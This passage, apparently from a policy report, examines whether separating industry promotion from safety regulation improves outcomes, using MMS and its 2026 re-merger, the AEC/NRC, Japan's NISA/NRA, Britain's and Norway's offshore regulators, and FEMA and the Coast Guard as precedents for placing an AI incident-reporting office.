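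This account of why MMS favored drilling is strong, but one inference Carrigan relies on is less convincing. He reasons that if the agency had sacrificed safety for revenue, its revenue work should have gone well and its safety work should have shown signs of trouble. But between 1986 and 2009, Congress's audit office, now called the Government Accountability Office (GAO), wrote 34 reports focused on MMS's revenue collection and only seven focused on its offshore work. However, auditors can find a missing royalty payment more easily than a missing safety rule, which may go unnoticed until a well blows out. Biber's theory predicts the same imbalance whether or not the safety work was sound, because overseers attend to what they can measure. Carrigan himself warns that a low spill count can hide serious problems when accidents are rare and extreme.

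His budget figures also suggest that MMS suffered from displacement as well as conflict. Each scandal over royalties brought the revenue division more money. That division's staff grew from 466 in 1983 to 691 in 1997, while the offshore division's shrank from almost 1,100 to 853. Over roughly the same period, the regulatory program's budget fell by 24% after inflation. Until Congress let the agency keep some rent, each extra $1 million for revenue collection was associated with about $2.1 million less for offshore work. That estimate comes from only 27 yearly budgets, so it can't establish that the increases caused the cuts. Still, safety could have lost money to revenue collection even if no inspector thought about royalties.

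Carrigan doubts that a separate safety agency would have acted very differently under the same pressure, though he concedes that separation might have shielded its officials from that pressure somewhat. Similarly, an independent office for AI incident reports would still depend on a legislature that might want faster AI development.

### How regulators with other duties compare

Carrigan also tested whether MMS was typical. From 2002 to 2008 the White House budget office graded nearly every federal program. Carrigan matched 1,062 programs to 144 agencies. He used only the part of the grade, scored from 0 to 100, that measured whether a program met its goals. He then averaged these scores for each agency, weighting them by program funding. He counted an agency as mixed if it ran at least one regulatory program and at least one of another kind.

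| Type of agency | Number of agencies | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation only | 11 | 63.3 |
| No regulation | 95 | 56.2 |
| Regulation and other work | 38 | 47.9 |

Mixed agencies scored about 9 points lower than all other agencies combined. After Carrigan adjusted for funding and compared agencies within the same department, the gap was 9.5 points, or about a fifth of a mixed agency's average score. That estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1 point to about 18. Mixed agencies scored 24% lower than the pure regulators alone. The Cato Institute's review of the book gives this shortfall as 32%, but that is how much higher the pure regulators scored than the mixed agencies.

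In agencies that combined regulation with other work, regulatory programs averaged 49.0 and the other programs 48.2. If these agencies had typically sacrificed regulation to their other work, as MMS is usually said to have done, the regulatory programs should have scored lower. Combining duties seems to go with worse results on both.

Confusion about goals explains part of the gap. About 29% of employees in mixed agencies strongly agreed that they knew how their work related to the agency's goals, compared with about 32% elsewhere. Mixed agencies still scored substantially worse after Carrigan accounted for this, and he suspects that the difficulty of coordinating different kinds of work explains some of the rest.

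The grades are a rough measure of performance. The Bush White House graded its own programs, and it gave higher grades to agencies with conservative reputations. The difference in reputation between the Labor Department and the Interior Department corresponded to about 11 points, more than the effect of mixing duties, though Carrigan also adjusted for reputation. An agency could also score well by meeting undemanding goals. With only 11 pure regulators, a few unusual agencies could change that group's average considerably. Because Carrigan could not follow agencies as they gained or lost duties, the comparison can't establish that separating a mixed agency would raise its score.

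### The split, and the merger of 2026

Salazar ordered the breakup on May 19, 2010, and abolished MMS on June 18, according to the Department of the Interior's *OCS Safety Oversight Board Report*. A temporary bureau took over while the department divided the work three ways:

- The Office of Natural Resources Revenue (ONRR) took over royalties in October 2010. The move was quick because the revenue division already ran separately.
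- The Bureau of Ocean Energy Management (BOEM) took over leasing and environmental review in October 2011.
- The Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE) took over safety rules and inspections, also in October 2011.

Separating leasing from safety took longer than separating out revenue collection because, as department officials told Congress, the work of leasing and safety was "tightly interconnected". All three functions stayed inside the Interior Department, whereas Britain and Norway moved offshore safety out of their energy ministries.

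It is hard to tell whether the split itself improved safety, because the government also tightened its rules on well control and blowout preventers, made safety-management systems mandatory and expanded its capacity for inspections. In 2016 the GAO reported that BSEE's continuing reorganization had made limited progress on long-standing problems with its investigations, environmental compliance and enforcement.

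The government put leasing and safety back together in 2026, fifteen years after separating them. The Department of the Interior (2026) announced the plan on April 3, and Interior Secretary Doug Burgum signed the order, *Establishment of the Marine Minerals Administration*, on July 10. The order merges BOEM and BSEE into the new bureau and leaves ONRR separate.

Burgum defends the merger partly on grounds of efficiency, since the two bureaus had duplicate leaders and computer systems and spent effort coordinating overlapping work. He also argues that the Deepwater Horizon disaster came mainly from failures by the companies, not from the organization of MMS, and that the safety rules adopted since then remain in force. According to the order, the merger will also help advance the administration's "energy dominance" priorities. Jim Noe, an energy lawyer, attributes the merger to a long-discussed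 wish for efficiency, not to pressure from the oil industry (Holland & Knight, *Shrunken Offshore Energy Regulator Faces an Outsize Challenge*, 2026). Democrats and environmentalists object that the merger reverses a key reform (Stevenson, *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger*, 2026).

Carrigan's work supports part of Burgum's case. He warned in 2012 that separating leasing from safety would bring back the coordination problems that existed before MMS, and Burgum now complains of such problems. But the order keeps revenue collection separate from both to avoid a conflict of interest, and Carrigan found little evidence that collecting revenue had affected safety. The order also reunites leasing and safety, the two duties whose goals Carrigan thought could conflict, under a president who wants more drilling. The new bureau's director has nine months to settle the bureau's structure,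 including who has authority over safety enforcement.

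## Does splitting promotion from safety help? Nuclear power and North Sea oil

Governments have moved safety regulation out of other agencies that promoted an industry. The United States did this for nuclear power in 1975, Britain for offshore oil in 1991, Norway for offshore oil in 2004, and Japan for nuclear power in 2012. As with the breakup of MMS, most of these reforms also changed the rules, the budget or the regulator's legal powers. Norway changed little else, but its split was also the smallest.

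### The Atomic Energy Commission

From 1954 the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) had to both encourage companies to build nuclear power plants and decide whether those plants were safe. Its critics focused on its safety research, especially on what would happen if a large pipe broke and a reactor lost its cooling water. Emergency pumps are meant to flood the core before the fuel melts. In small-scale tests in Idaho in 1970 and 1971, most of the emergency water escaped through the break without cooling the core. AEC officials replied that the apparatus was too small to represent a real reactor, but they had no results from a large test to counter these findings.

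The division that ran this research also developed the breeder reactor, which makes more fuel than it uses and was the AEC's favorite project. Scientists at the national laboratories complained that the breeder took priority over the safety of ordinary reactors. At public hearings that began in January 1972, some of them testified that they doubted the AEC's rules on emergency cooling. The AEC had both problems that MMS later had. The breeder displaced safety research, and bad test results conflicted with the AEC's wish to license plants that companies were already building.

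The AEC began to correct itself before Congress abolished it. In 1973 its chair, Dixy Lee Ray, moved safety research into a separate division. At the end of that year the commission tightened the cooling rules, lowering the maximum temperature allowed for the metal around the fuel from 2,300 to 2,200 degrees Fahrenheit. So an agency that promoted reactors could still tighten its rules under enough public pressure.

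The Energy Reorganization Act of 1974 gave licensing and safety to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which opened in January 1975. Research and reactor development went to a separate energy agency. The NRC inherited the AEC's regulatory staff and most of its rules.

### Three Mile Island

On March 28, 1979, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania and cooling water drained out. The operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling. About half the core melted, though little radiation escaped.

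President Carter appointed a commission under the mathematician John Kemeny to find out why. Its *Report Of The President's Commission On The Accident At Three Mile Island* found the NRC so preoccupied with licensing plants that it had not given overall safety primary consideration. One of the NRC's own commissioners thought the agency was still "fundamentally geared to trying to nurture a growing industry". The report also found that when a safety problem affected several plants, NRC staff labeled it "generic" and could then finish licensing any one plant without solving it.

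*Three Mile Island* (1980), a report by Congress's auditors at the GAO, reviewed eight investigations of the accident and found that the NRC had known about many of the deficiencies for some time but had not considered most of them important. One warning came from the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio in September 1977, when the same kind of valve stuck open and the operators made the same mistake. That reactor was running at low power and was not damaged. The NRC looked into the event but did not warn the operators of similar plants about the error.

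Congress had removed the legal duty to promote nuclear power, but the staff still judged their success by the licenses they issued. Licenses are easy to count, so Biber's theory of measurable duties would predict this focus even in an agency with no promotional role. The accident was an early test of the split, though, because the AEC had approved the reactor's construction in 1969 and the NRC was only four years old.

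No American power reactor has melted down since the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. After the accident, the NRC set up an office to analyze operating experience, the industry founded its own institute to inspect plants, and operators received much better training. Those changes responded directly to what went wrong, so they probably deserve more of the credit than the 1974 law that split promotion from safety.

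### NISA and the Fukushima disaster

Japan kept promotion and safety together for much longer. The Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) promoted nuclear power and also housed the agency that regulated it, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA). Officials moved between the two as a normal part of their careers. On March 11, 2011, a tsunami knocked out the power needed to cool the reactors at Fukushima Daiichi, a plant owned by the utility TEPCO, and three of them melted down.

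Japan's parliament set up an independent commission, whose ten members held 900 hours of hearings, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *A manmade accident*. In 2012 the commission concluded that NISA's relationship with TEPCO amounted to regulatory capture. It called the disaster "manmade" and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and the company. In its executive summary, reproduced in beSpacific's *Report*, the commission traced the root causes to organizational and regulatory systems rather than the competence of particular individuals. By 2006, for example, both NISA and TEPCO knew that a tsunami higher than the plant's grounds could cut off all power, but NISA didn't make the company act.

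NISA's place inside METI can't fully explain the Fukushima accident. A second body outside the ministry, the Nuclear Safety Commission, was supposed to check NISA's work. In its 1990 design guide, the commission told companies that they need not plan for a long loss of all power, which is what happened at Fukushima. The Onagawa plant, which had the same regulator but a different owner, was closer to the earthquake and survived, largely because its builders had put it on higher ground.

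### Japan's new regulator since 2012

The Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA) replaced NISA in September 2012. It is attached to the Environment Ministry, but its five commissioners decide independently of ministers. Most of its first staff came from NISA, and the law limits their transfer back to ministries that promote nuclear power.

The NRA has made decisions that are hard to imagine from NISA. Its new safety standards took effect in July 2013, and no Japanese reactor ran from September of that year until August 2015. From 2021 until December 2023, it barred TEPCO from operating the Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant because of security failures there. In November 2024 it rejected a restart outright for the first time, because the owner of the Tsuruga 2 reactor could not rule out an active fault beneath it. In January 2026 a reactor at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa became the fifteenth in the country to restart,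 compared with the 54 reactors Japan had before the disaster.

These decisions are the best evidence in any of the four countries that separation matters, because each imposed large costs on a company that METI wanted to see succeed. But the NRA's legal powers may also explain them, since the law that created it let it apply new standards to existing reactors, which NISA could not do. Courts and local governors also kept some reactors shut. A count of accidents would be weak evidence, because so few reactors were running for most of the period.

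The NRA also depends on what companies tell it. In January 2026 Chubu Electric admitted that it might have misrepresented earthquake data in its application to restart the Hamaoka plant. The NRA had already broadly accepted the company's estimate of how hard the ground might shake, and it started asking questions only after an outside tip. It then halted the review, so it was independent enough to act, but its own specialists had not found the problem.

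### Piper Alpha and Lord Cullen's reasons

On July 6, 1988, gas exploded on Piper Alpha, an oil platform that Occidental operated in the British North Sea, and the fires that followed killed 167 people. Britain's Department of Energy was responsible for both oil production and platform safety. Energy Voice notes that some people saw this as a conflict of interest. In 1990, a public inquiry under the Scottish judge Lord Cullen recommended moving responsibility for safety to the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which already regulated large industrial plants on land.

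Conflict of interest was apparently not Cullen's reason. According to Hansard (1990), the official record of debates, the energy secretary, John Wakeham, told Parliament that Cullen had not based the recommendation on independence and had found no evidence that the department put production before safety. Wakeham was defending his own department, so his summary deserves some caution. He also described the choice as close. Cullen favored the HSE "on balance", while in 1980 the majority of an earlier committee had, also on balance, favored leaving safety with the department. Wakeham thought the conclusions differed because the industry had since become more complex and the HSE's parent body had developed.

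Cullen's main proposal was to require each operator to write a safety case, a document showing that it had identified the major hazards on an installation and had adequate systems to control them. The regulator would decide whether to accept the case and would then audit the operator's systems, instead of mostly checking equipment. The HSE was better prepared for this new kind of regulation because it had assessed simpler safety reports from chemical plants since the 1980s. In the two-task model, its older work reduced the effort needed for the new work.

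Cullen also found that the department had too few inspectors and that they were "inadequately trained, guided and led". Frank Dobson, speaking for the opposition, said the department had eight full-time field inspectors for 217 installations at the time of the disaster. Wakeham answered that it now had 60 inspectors and had raised their pay by 23% to attract more.

The HSE took over offshore safety in April 1991. Barrell (1992), its first head of offshore safety, reported in *Control of Major Hazards Offshore* that the government planned to raise the yearly budget from £13 million to £35 million within four years. The staff grew from about 100 to 226 in the first year. Parliament also passed a law protecting offshore safety representatives from dismissal for doing that job. The transfer combined safety work as well as separating it from promotion. The oil companies themselves had asked for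 one authority to replace the four bodies that shared the work, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *UKOOA Proposes Single Regulatory Entity*.

Leaks under the Department of Energy and the HSE can't be properly compared, because the HSE's database of them begins in October 1992 and there is no matching count for the Department's years. The database recorded 27 significant releases of oil and gas in 2024 and no major ones, according to *Hydrocarbon Releases* (2025).

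No disaster on the scale of Piper Alpha has happened in British waters since the transfer, but that is only weak evidence that the reforms worked. Offshore drilling there began in 1964, so the old system had one such disaster in 27 years. If the reforms had no effect and disasters of that size kept happening at random at the same rate, the chance of none in the next 35 years would be e^(−35/27), or about 27%.

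### Norway's split of 2004

Norway has much better figures. The Norwegian Petroleum Directorate managed the country's oil and gas resources and also supervised safety until January 1, 2004, when the government turned its safety division into a separate agency, now called Havtil. The two functions were already partly separate before the reform. The safety division had reported to the labor ministry while the rest of the directorate reported to the petroleum ministry, and the new agency was essentially the old division, as Havtil's *Our history* explains.

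Before the split, the directorate had started one of the most thorough collections of near misses in any industry. In the late 1990s unions claimed that offshore work was as dangerous as in the 1970s, while companies claimed it had never been safer. The directorate began gathering data in 1999 to settle the argument. Vinnem (2025), in *Risk Level project in Norwegian oil and gas*, describes the method, which he helped to develop. Each year the agency counts the events that could lead to a major accident, such as gas leaks and ships on a collision course. It weights each event by the number of deaths it would be expected to cause on that type of installation, adds up the results, and divides the total by the hours worked offshore. According to Vinnem, both sides quickly accepted the figures.

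The table shows leaks of oil or gas above 0.1 kilograms per second, the smallest that the agency thinks could start a major accident.

| Period | Leaks per year | Who supervised safety |
|---|---|---|
| Just after 2000 | About 40 | Division of the Petroleum Directorate |
| 2005 | No more than 20 | Separate agency under the labor ministry |
| 2007 | 10 | Same |
| 2008–2010 | 14 or 15 | Same |
| 2012 | 6 | Same |
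| 2025 | 5 | Separate agency under the energy ministry |

Leaks fell by about three-quarters between the early 2000s and 2007, but the effort behind this drop began before the split. The industry association started a project to halve leaks in 2003, under pressure from the authorities, according to Havtil's *RNNP 2009*. The combined directorate was still in charge then. Equinor's *Fewer gas leaks last year* (2005) reports that serious leaks at installations run by Statoil, the state oil company, dropped from 27 in 2002 to 12 in 2004. A new agency could hardly have achieved that in its first year. Leaks rose by about half after 2007 and fell again by 2012, though the regulator did not change.

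In 2023 the government moved the agency under the petroleum ministry, partly because of security concerns after Russia invaded Ukraine. Its powers did not change, as Havtil's *Petroleum and energy minister takes charge of PSA* notes. The number of near misses has stayed roughly level, with 34 in 2025, but the backlog of preventive maintenance on fixed installations nearly doubled that year, according to Havtil's *RNNP 2025* (2026). It is too early to tell from these figures whether the move has affected safety.

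### What a split costs

Moving a duty disrupts it for a while. Hansard (1991) records Wakeham telling Parliament that Cullen had warned the transfer to the HSE would take time and inevitably cause disruption. The new body also needs people who understand the industry. The quickest solution is to take the old agency's staff, as the NRC, the NRA and Havtil all did, but those staff bring their old habits. Britain reduced this problem by hiring more than 100 extra people in a year, which required a government willing to pay for them.

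A split can also leave gaps between agencies. Australia had a regulator devoted to offshore safety when a gas pipeline exploded in Western Australia in June 2008. The governments involved appointed a panel and asked it to examine how the offshore regulators worked together. *Better practice and the effectiveness of NOPSA* (Australian Government, 2009), the panel's report, came out two months before the Montara well blew out in the Timor Sea and leaked oil for more than ten weeks. The safety regulator was responsible for people on the platform, but a department of the Northern Territory government oversaw the well. Australia later gave the safety regulator responsibility for wells too.

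A split can also leave the safety agency politically weak, though this drawback takes the longest to appear. A promotional agency has an industry and a powerful ministry behind it, while support for a safety agency is strongest just after a disaster and then fades. In 2013 the HSE merged its offshore division into a larger energy division. The offshore workers' union RMT objected that this undermined Cullen's reforms, Energy Voice reported. In 2023 Japan's parliament moved the limit on reactors' working lives from the NRA's law to one that METI administers, and one of the five NRA commissioners voted against the related changes to the safety rules. In the United States, Congress restored some of the promotion in 2024, fifty years after separating it from safety, by requiring the NRC to rewrite its mission statement so that regulation would not unnecessarily limit the use of nuclear power.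 A 2025 executive order then set an 18-month limit for decisions on new reactors.

A less drastic option is to separate the duties inside one agency. After a helicopter crash killed 17 people off Newfoundland in 2009, the retired judge Robert Wells recommended an independent safety regulator modeled on those in Norway, Britain and Australia, as Petroleum News reported. By then the local oil board had already put safety and operations into separate departments, according to Helicopters Magazine. The AEC's separate research division and Norway's old directorate both suggest that internal separation can help a good deal, although neither arrangement faced decades of political pressure.

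### How much of the improvement came from structure

Norway came closest to changing only the structure, but leaks there were already falling. The AEC tightened its rules without a split, and Britain changed almost everything at once. Reforms that follow a disaster also tend to look successful, because disasters are rare and the following years would usually have been better even without reform.

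The evidence suggests that separating promotion from safety helps modestly when a regulator already knows about a danger and has to act against the industry's interests, as the NRA did at Tsuruga. It does much less to help a regulator notice the danger. The NRC was independent when it failed to pass on the warning from Davis-Besse, and so was the NRA when it accepted Chubu Electric's earthquake data. An office that receives AI incident reports will seldom have to decide whether to shut something down. Most of its work will resemble the Davis-Besse case, where somebody had to recognize that a harmless event at one company was about to happen at another. Keeping the office separate from an agency that promotes AI would make it easier to publish an embarrassing warning, but its staff would first have to understand the report.

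## FEMA and the Coast Guard: a duty inside a department with another priority

Mission displacement can leave a duty short of money and staff even when nobody opposes it. One way to tell displacement from mission conflict is to ask whether more money would fix the problem. A bigger budget would not have settled the conflict between leasing and safety at MMS, but a duty that suffers only from displacement should mostly recover once it has its own money and staff.

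The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which coordinates disaster relief, and the Coast Guard both joined the new Department of Homeland Security on March 1, 2003. Congress had created the department after the attacks of September 11, 2001, mainly to prevent terrorism, but no one there opposed hurricane relief or rescuing sailors. When Hurricane Katrina struck two and a half years later, FEMA failed badly, while the Coast Guard rescued more than 30,000 people.

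### Nuclear war and hurricanes in one agency

FEMA had trouble with competing duties long before 2003. President Carter created it in 1979 by merging the Pentagon's civil defense agency, which prepared for nuclear attack, with more than 100 disaster programs that answered to 20 congressional committees. *Reputation and Federal Emergency Preparedness Agencies, 1948-2003* (Roberts, 2004) describes three groups of staff who had little in common. The civil defense officials tended to be the most senior. The disaster relief staff had felt so close to the president that they used to answer the phone with "White House". The third group came from firefighting programs.

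Under President Reagan, FEMA put nuclear war and terrorism first. A colleague said that Louis Giuffrida, Reagan's first FEMA director, wanted the agency to be a "junior CIA or FBI". One of Giuffrida's deputies drafted a secret plan for martial law in a national crisis. The attorney general objected to FEMA's ambitions in 1984, and Giuffrida resigned the next year after a fraud investigation. In 1993, about 38% of FEMA's staff and 27% of its budget, excluding the disaster relief fund, still went to national security.

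Hurricane Andrew hit southern Florida in August 1992. According to Washington Monthly, it left nearly 200,000 people homeless, and FEMA was "nowhere to be found" for three days. Roberts is less critical, writing that FEMA had sent communications equipment before the storm arrived, but the local officials who were supposed to say what they needed were victims themselves. President Bush sent nearly 20,000 troops and put his transportation secretary in charge.

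Congress commissioned a review from the National Academy of Public Administration, which advises on government management. The review, *Coping with Catastrophe* (1993), accused FEMA's national security staff of withholding advanced communications and transport equipment from disaster work for fear of exposing secrets. William Cumming, a lawyer who had worked at FEMA since its founding, told Roberts that the agency had allowed such use since 1984 but had too few people and too little money for both disaster work and national security. The academy was describing a conflict between the two jobs, whereas Cumming was describing displacement, in which one job takes staff and money from the other.

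### Witt's recovery

James Lee Witt, who had run the Arkansas emergency office, became FEMA's director in 1993. He organized the agency around "all hazards", the idea that it should build abilities useful in any disaster, such as evacuation and damage assessment. He appointed experienced deputies and courted the members of Congress who wanted to abolish the agency. Within a few years President Clinton was calling FEMA the most popular agency in government.

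FEMA improved without moving to another department, which supports Selznick's view that a leader can redefine a mission. But Roberts points out that federal disaster spending rose under Witt, and that no catastrophic disaster struck in his eight years. *How FEMA Could Lose America's Next Great War* complains that civil defense and national mobilization programs ended abruptly in 1993 as disaster relief became the priority, and that they would be hard to restart. For decades before that, nuclear war planning had mostly taken priority over disaster relief.

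### What FEMA lost after 2003

Witt had sat in Clinton's Cabinet as FEMA's director. After FEMA moved into the Department of Homeland Security, its director reported to the Secretary and had to ask the department for money before the White House would consider a request.

Roberts, writing a year before Katrina, thought FEMA's reputation had saved it from becoming a counterterrorism agency. He was right about the mission, since FEMA's staff still judged themselves by how well they handled disasters. But the department could take away what FEMA needed to carry out that mission without changing the mission itself. Congress had told FEMA to write the national plan for responding to disasters. According to *A Failure of Initiative* (2006), the House select committee's report on Katrina, the department first gave the job to the Transportation Security Administration, the airport screening agency,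 which relied on a contractor.

In January 2004 Secretary Tom Ridge moved many of FEMA's preparedness grants to an office that had come from the Justice Department and focused on terrorism, overruling an objection from FEMA's director, Michael Brown. *Former FEMA Director Michael Brown Testifies Before Senate Homeland Security Committee* (2006), a CNN transcript, records Brown telling senators that Ridge himself, as a congressman in 1989, had called separating preparedness from response a "fatal flaw." Through the grants, FEMA's staff had helped states write their plans and run their exercises. Alabama's emergency director testified that without the grants, states saw FEMA's staff only when disaster struck.

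By fiscal 2005 almost three of every four dollars in the department's grants for police, firefighters and other first responders went to programs aimed at terrorism, as GAO calculated that July:

| Grant program | Amount, fiscal 2005 | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
| State Homeland Security Grants | About $1.1 billion | Terrorism |
| Urban Area Security Initiative | $885 million | Terrorism |
| Law Enforcement Terrorism Prevention | $400 million | Terrorism |
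| Assistance to Firefighters | $715 million | All hazards |
| Emergency Management Performance Grants | $180 million | All hazards |
| Other programs | $65 million | All hazards |

These figures are weaker evidence of displacement than they look. Congress wrote the terrorism purpose into the three largest programs, so it might have split the money the same way if FEMA had stayed independent. All-hazards grants had also grown since 2001, though more slowly. GAO found that 30 of the 36 abilities the department wanted in first responders were useful in any kind of disaster, so preparing for a bombing should also have helped them respond to a flood.

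The rules sometimes prevented that. The homeland security director of New Orleans applied for grant money to buy cheap flat-bottomed boats for flood rescues but did not get it. Alabama ran about 50 exercises a year, and nearly all needed a terrorism scenario to qualify for federal funds.

FEMA was short of staff and money when Katrina struck. About 500 of its roughly 2,500 permanent positions were vacant, and eight of its ten regional directors were temporary. Its national emergency response teams, which take charge of federal work at a disaster, had shrunk to about 25 members each, from between 125 and 175 after September 11. In June 2004 the officials who led FEMA's disaster operations warned Brown that the teams had "zero funding for training, exercises, or team equipment". FEMA asked for $100 million for catastrophic planning in fiscal 2004 and $80 million for its response teams in fiscal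 2005. The department refused both requests, according to the chapter *The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA)* in the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Hurricane Katrina* (2006).

Officials disputed how much FEMA's existing budget shrank. Brown said the department had taken $77.9 million over three years, or 14.8% of FEMA's discretionary spending. The department's finance chief replied that much of this money had paid to start the department or had gone with functions that moved elsewhere, but conceded that $25 million had come out of FEMA's base budget. The department also took 448 positions from FEMA in 2003, although 200 of them belonged to the inspector general's office and had never involved disaster work. FEMA's acting operations chief said the agency could not fill vacancies because it had to pay its share of the department's costs.

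### Katrina and the other explanations

Katrina reached Louisiana and Mississippi on August 29, 2005. Levees failed, most of New Orleans flooded, and more than 1,300 people died. The House committee concluded that FEMA's staffing, training and organization had made its poor performance in a disaster that large "all but inevitable". The Senate committee found "no evidence" that putting FEMA in the department was itself a problem, and wanted to keep it there.

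The two committees disagreed less than this suggests. The Senate committee also called the separation of preparedness from response a mistake, but it blamed the department's leaders rather than FEMA's place in the department. Yet two secretaries in a row made the same choice. Michael Chertoff, who succeeded Ridge, announced in July 2005 that he would remove FEMA's remaining preparedness work, a change that took effect only after the storm. Any leader responsible for preventing terrorism will tend to make such choices.

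Still, the Senate committee had good reasons to doubt that independence would fix FEMA. The agency was independent during Hurricane Andrew and made some of the same errors. David Walker, the head of GAO, noted that the Coast Guard was in the department too, and thought leadership and resources mattered more than location. But the Coast Guard had about 44,500 full-time positions in 2003, a fast-growing budget, and legal protection that FEMA lacked. So the comparison mostly shows that a large service with its own money can do well inside a department that would leave a smaller one short of resources.

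Many people blamed Brown, who had spent about ten years as a commissioner of the International Arabian Horse Association and had little experience of emergencies before joining FEMA. His deputy had organized campaign events. Eric Tolbert, who directed FEMA's response work until February 2005, said political appointees in the top ranks were "what killed us". The White House picked Brown just as it had picked Witt, so a host agency's mission cannot explain those appointments. But several managers below Brown had decades of experience, and better appointees would still have inherited response teams of 25 people.

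State and local officials also made serious mistakes. New Orleans ordered a mandatory evacuation only the day before the storm arrived, and House investigators blamed all levels of government, according to WUSF's *House Report Cites Failures on Katrina Response* (2006). The storm would have strained even a well-functioning FEMA. The House committee noted that in some respects the agency's response was larger than any before it.

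Displacement probably made a bad response worse, though nobody can say by how much. Its effects took time to appear. FEMA successfully handled four hurricanes in Florida in 2004, when it was already inside the department. In April 2005, less than five months before Katrina, Dave Liebersbach, who led the association of state emergency managers, told Congress that this success rested on programs from earlier years. He predicted that FEMA would fail if the same thing happened five years later.

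### What Congress wrote into law in 2006

The Senate committee proposed abolishing FEMA and creating a new agency as a "distinct entity" inside the department, according to American City & County's *Senate Homeland Security Committee*. Congress kept the name and took up most of the idea in the Post-Katrina Emergency Management Reform Act of October 2006. Its main protections answer particular complaints about the years before Katrina:

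- The secretary may not substantially reduce FEMA's powers, functions or ability to do its work unless Congress passes a law allowing it.
- The department may not divert FEMA's assets or functions to the continuing use of another unit. Temporary assignments are allowed if they do not reduce FEMA's abilities.
- The administrator must have a demonstrated knowledge of emergency management and at least five years of executive experience.
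- The administrator is the principal adviser on emergency management to the president as well as the secretary, and may make recommendations directly to Congress.
- Most of the preparedness work, including the grants, returned to FEMA.

The law cannot make Congress fund this work, and it is weaker against pressure from a president and a secretary who agree. Three temporary heads ran FEMA during 2025, none confirmed by the Senate for the job. Secretary Kristi Noem required her personal approval for spending above $100,000. That August, the department sent some FEMA employees to its immigration enforcement agency for 90 days to help with hiring. The law's exception for temporary assignments seems to permit this.

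At the start of 2026, FEMA was still inside the department, but its future was unsettled. President Trump had talked of phasing it out and had appointed a council to review it, while a House committee had approved a bill to make it independent again. FEMA is far larger than it was in 2005. Surf Wiki's *Federal Emergency Management Agency* gives a 2025 staff of more than 17,300, though that figure probably includes temporary workers, whom the count of 2,500 permanent positions excludes.

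### FEMA's part in nuclear emergencies

FEMA also provides the closest precedent for making an emergency agency responsible for a technical hazard. After the Three Mile Island accident, the Kemeny commission wanted FEMA to review state emergency plans for the areas around nuclear plants, and in December 1979 President Carter gave FEMA the lead in off-site emergency planning.

The job resembled FEMA's other work. FEMA staff check that state and local governments can warn, evacuate and shelter people living within about ten miles of a reactor, and they grade a large exercise at each site, normally every two years. FEMA then tells the NRC whether the plans give reasonable assurance of protecting the public, and the NRC considers that finding when it decides whether the plant may operate. Plant owners have paid for the program through fees since the 1990s, so it competes less directly with hurricane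 work for money.

FEMA relies on the NRC for almost everything about the reactor. The NRC judges the plant's own emergency plan and receives the operator's incident reports, so FEMA never had to decide whether a stuck valve was a sign of something worse. NRC staff also helped work out the ten-mile distance, using estimates of how much radiation an accident could release.

Reviewers have found weaknesses even in this limited role. Frank Petrone, FEMA's regional director in New York, wrote in a report on an exercise at the Shoreham plant that he could not give reasonable assurance. He resigned in 1986 after headquarters told him to remove the statement. New York State later hired Witt's consulting firm to examine the plans for Indian Point, north of New York City. In 2003 the firm concluded that the plans were designed more to comply with regulations than to protect people, and would not be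 adequate for a fast or large release. FEMA still approved them that July. In 2013 GAO found that FEMA and the NRC knew too little about how people living beyond the ten miles would react to an accident.

No American accident since 1979 has required an evacuation around a nuclear plant, so officials have tested the plans only in exercises. The arrangement suggests that an emergency agency can organize warnings about a technical hazard if a technical regulator tells it what is happening. An emergency office that receives AI incident reports has no such regulator.

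### The Coast Guard's hours

The Coast Guard records how many hours its ships, boats and aircraft spend on most of its duties, so displacement is easier to measure there than at FEMA. GAO's *Coast Guard* (2004) compares average yearly hours in the two years before September 11 with hours in fiscal 2003, which ended seven months after the Coast Guard joined the department. The last column gives the Coast Guard's own measure of its results.

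| Duty | Hours before | Hours in fiscal 2003 | Change | Result, fiscal 2001 to 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Port security | 19,291 | 254,640 | +1,220% | No measure yet |
| Defense readiness | 6,446 | 39,853 | +518% | Time units were combat-ready: 67% to 78% |
| Stopping migrants | 29,642 | 53,559 | +81% | Share stopped: 82.5% to 85.3% |
| Ice operations | 11,935 | 17,217 | +44% | Days waterways closed: 7 to 7 |
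| Aids to navigation | 112,148 | 110,456 | −2% | Collisions and groundings: 1,677 to 1,523 |
| Foreign fishing | 7,953 | 6,712 | −16% | Intrusions detected: 219 to 153 |
| Search and rescue | 82,689 | 64,383 | −22% | Lives saved: 84.2% to 87.7% |
| Domestic fishing | 91,255 | 67,576 | −26% | Fishermen obeying the rules: 98.6% to 97.1% |
| Stopping drugs | 122,694 | 69,268 | −44% | Cocaine seized: 11.7% to 10.6% (2002) |

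The five duties that shrank lost about 98,000 hours, while the other four gained about 298,000, so at least two-thirds of that gain came from new capacity. This somewhat overstates the new capacity, because an hour in a small harbor boat counts the same as an hour in an ocean-going ship, and the service had bought many small boats.

Drug enforcement lost the most hours, even though the 2002 law that created the department classed it as a homeland security mission. Search and rescue lost hours partly because fewer sailors called for help and because boats on security patrol were sometimes already nearby. The Coast Guard has to answer distress calls but can postpone fisheries patrols. AI incident work has a similar split between urgent warnings and the slower work of comparing reports.

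Most results held steady or improved despite the lost hours, which counts against the idea that displacement does much harm. The Coast Guard credited better intelligence and technology, but GAO found that it had little data to prove this. Some of the measures also make performance look better than it is, because a service that patrols less may miss more foreign fishing boats and so report fewer.

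### Whether the department caused the shift

Cohen, Cuéllar and Weingast (2006) argue in *Crisis Bureaucracy* that the new department displaced its agencies' older work partly by design. They say President Bush supported such a large department partly to advance domestic aims unrelated to terrorism. Giving agencies new security duties without enough new money would force them to take resources from their older work, including regulation that the administration disliked. Moe similarly argues that the winners in a political fight choose a structure to suit themselves.

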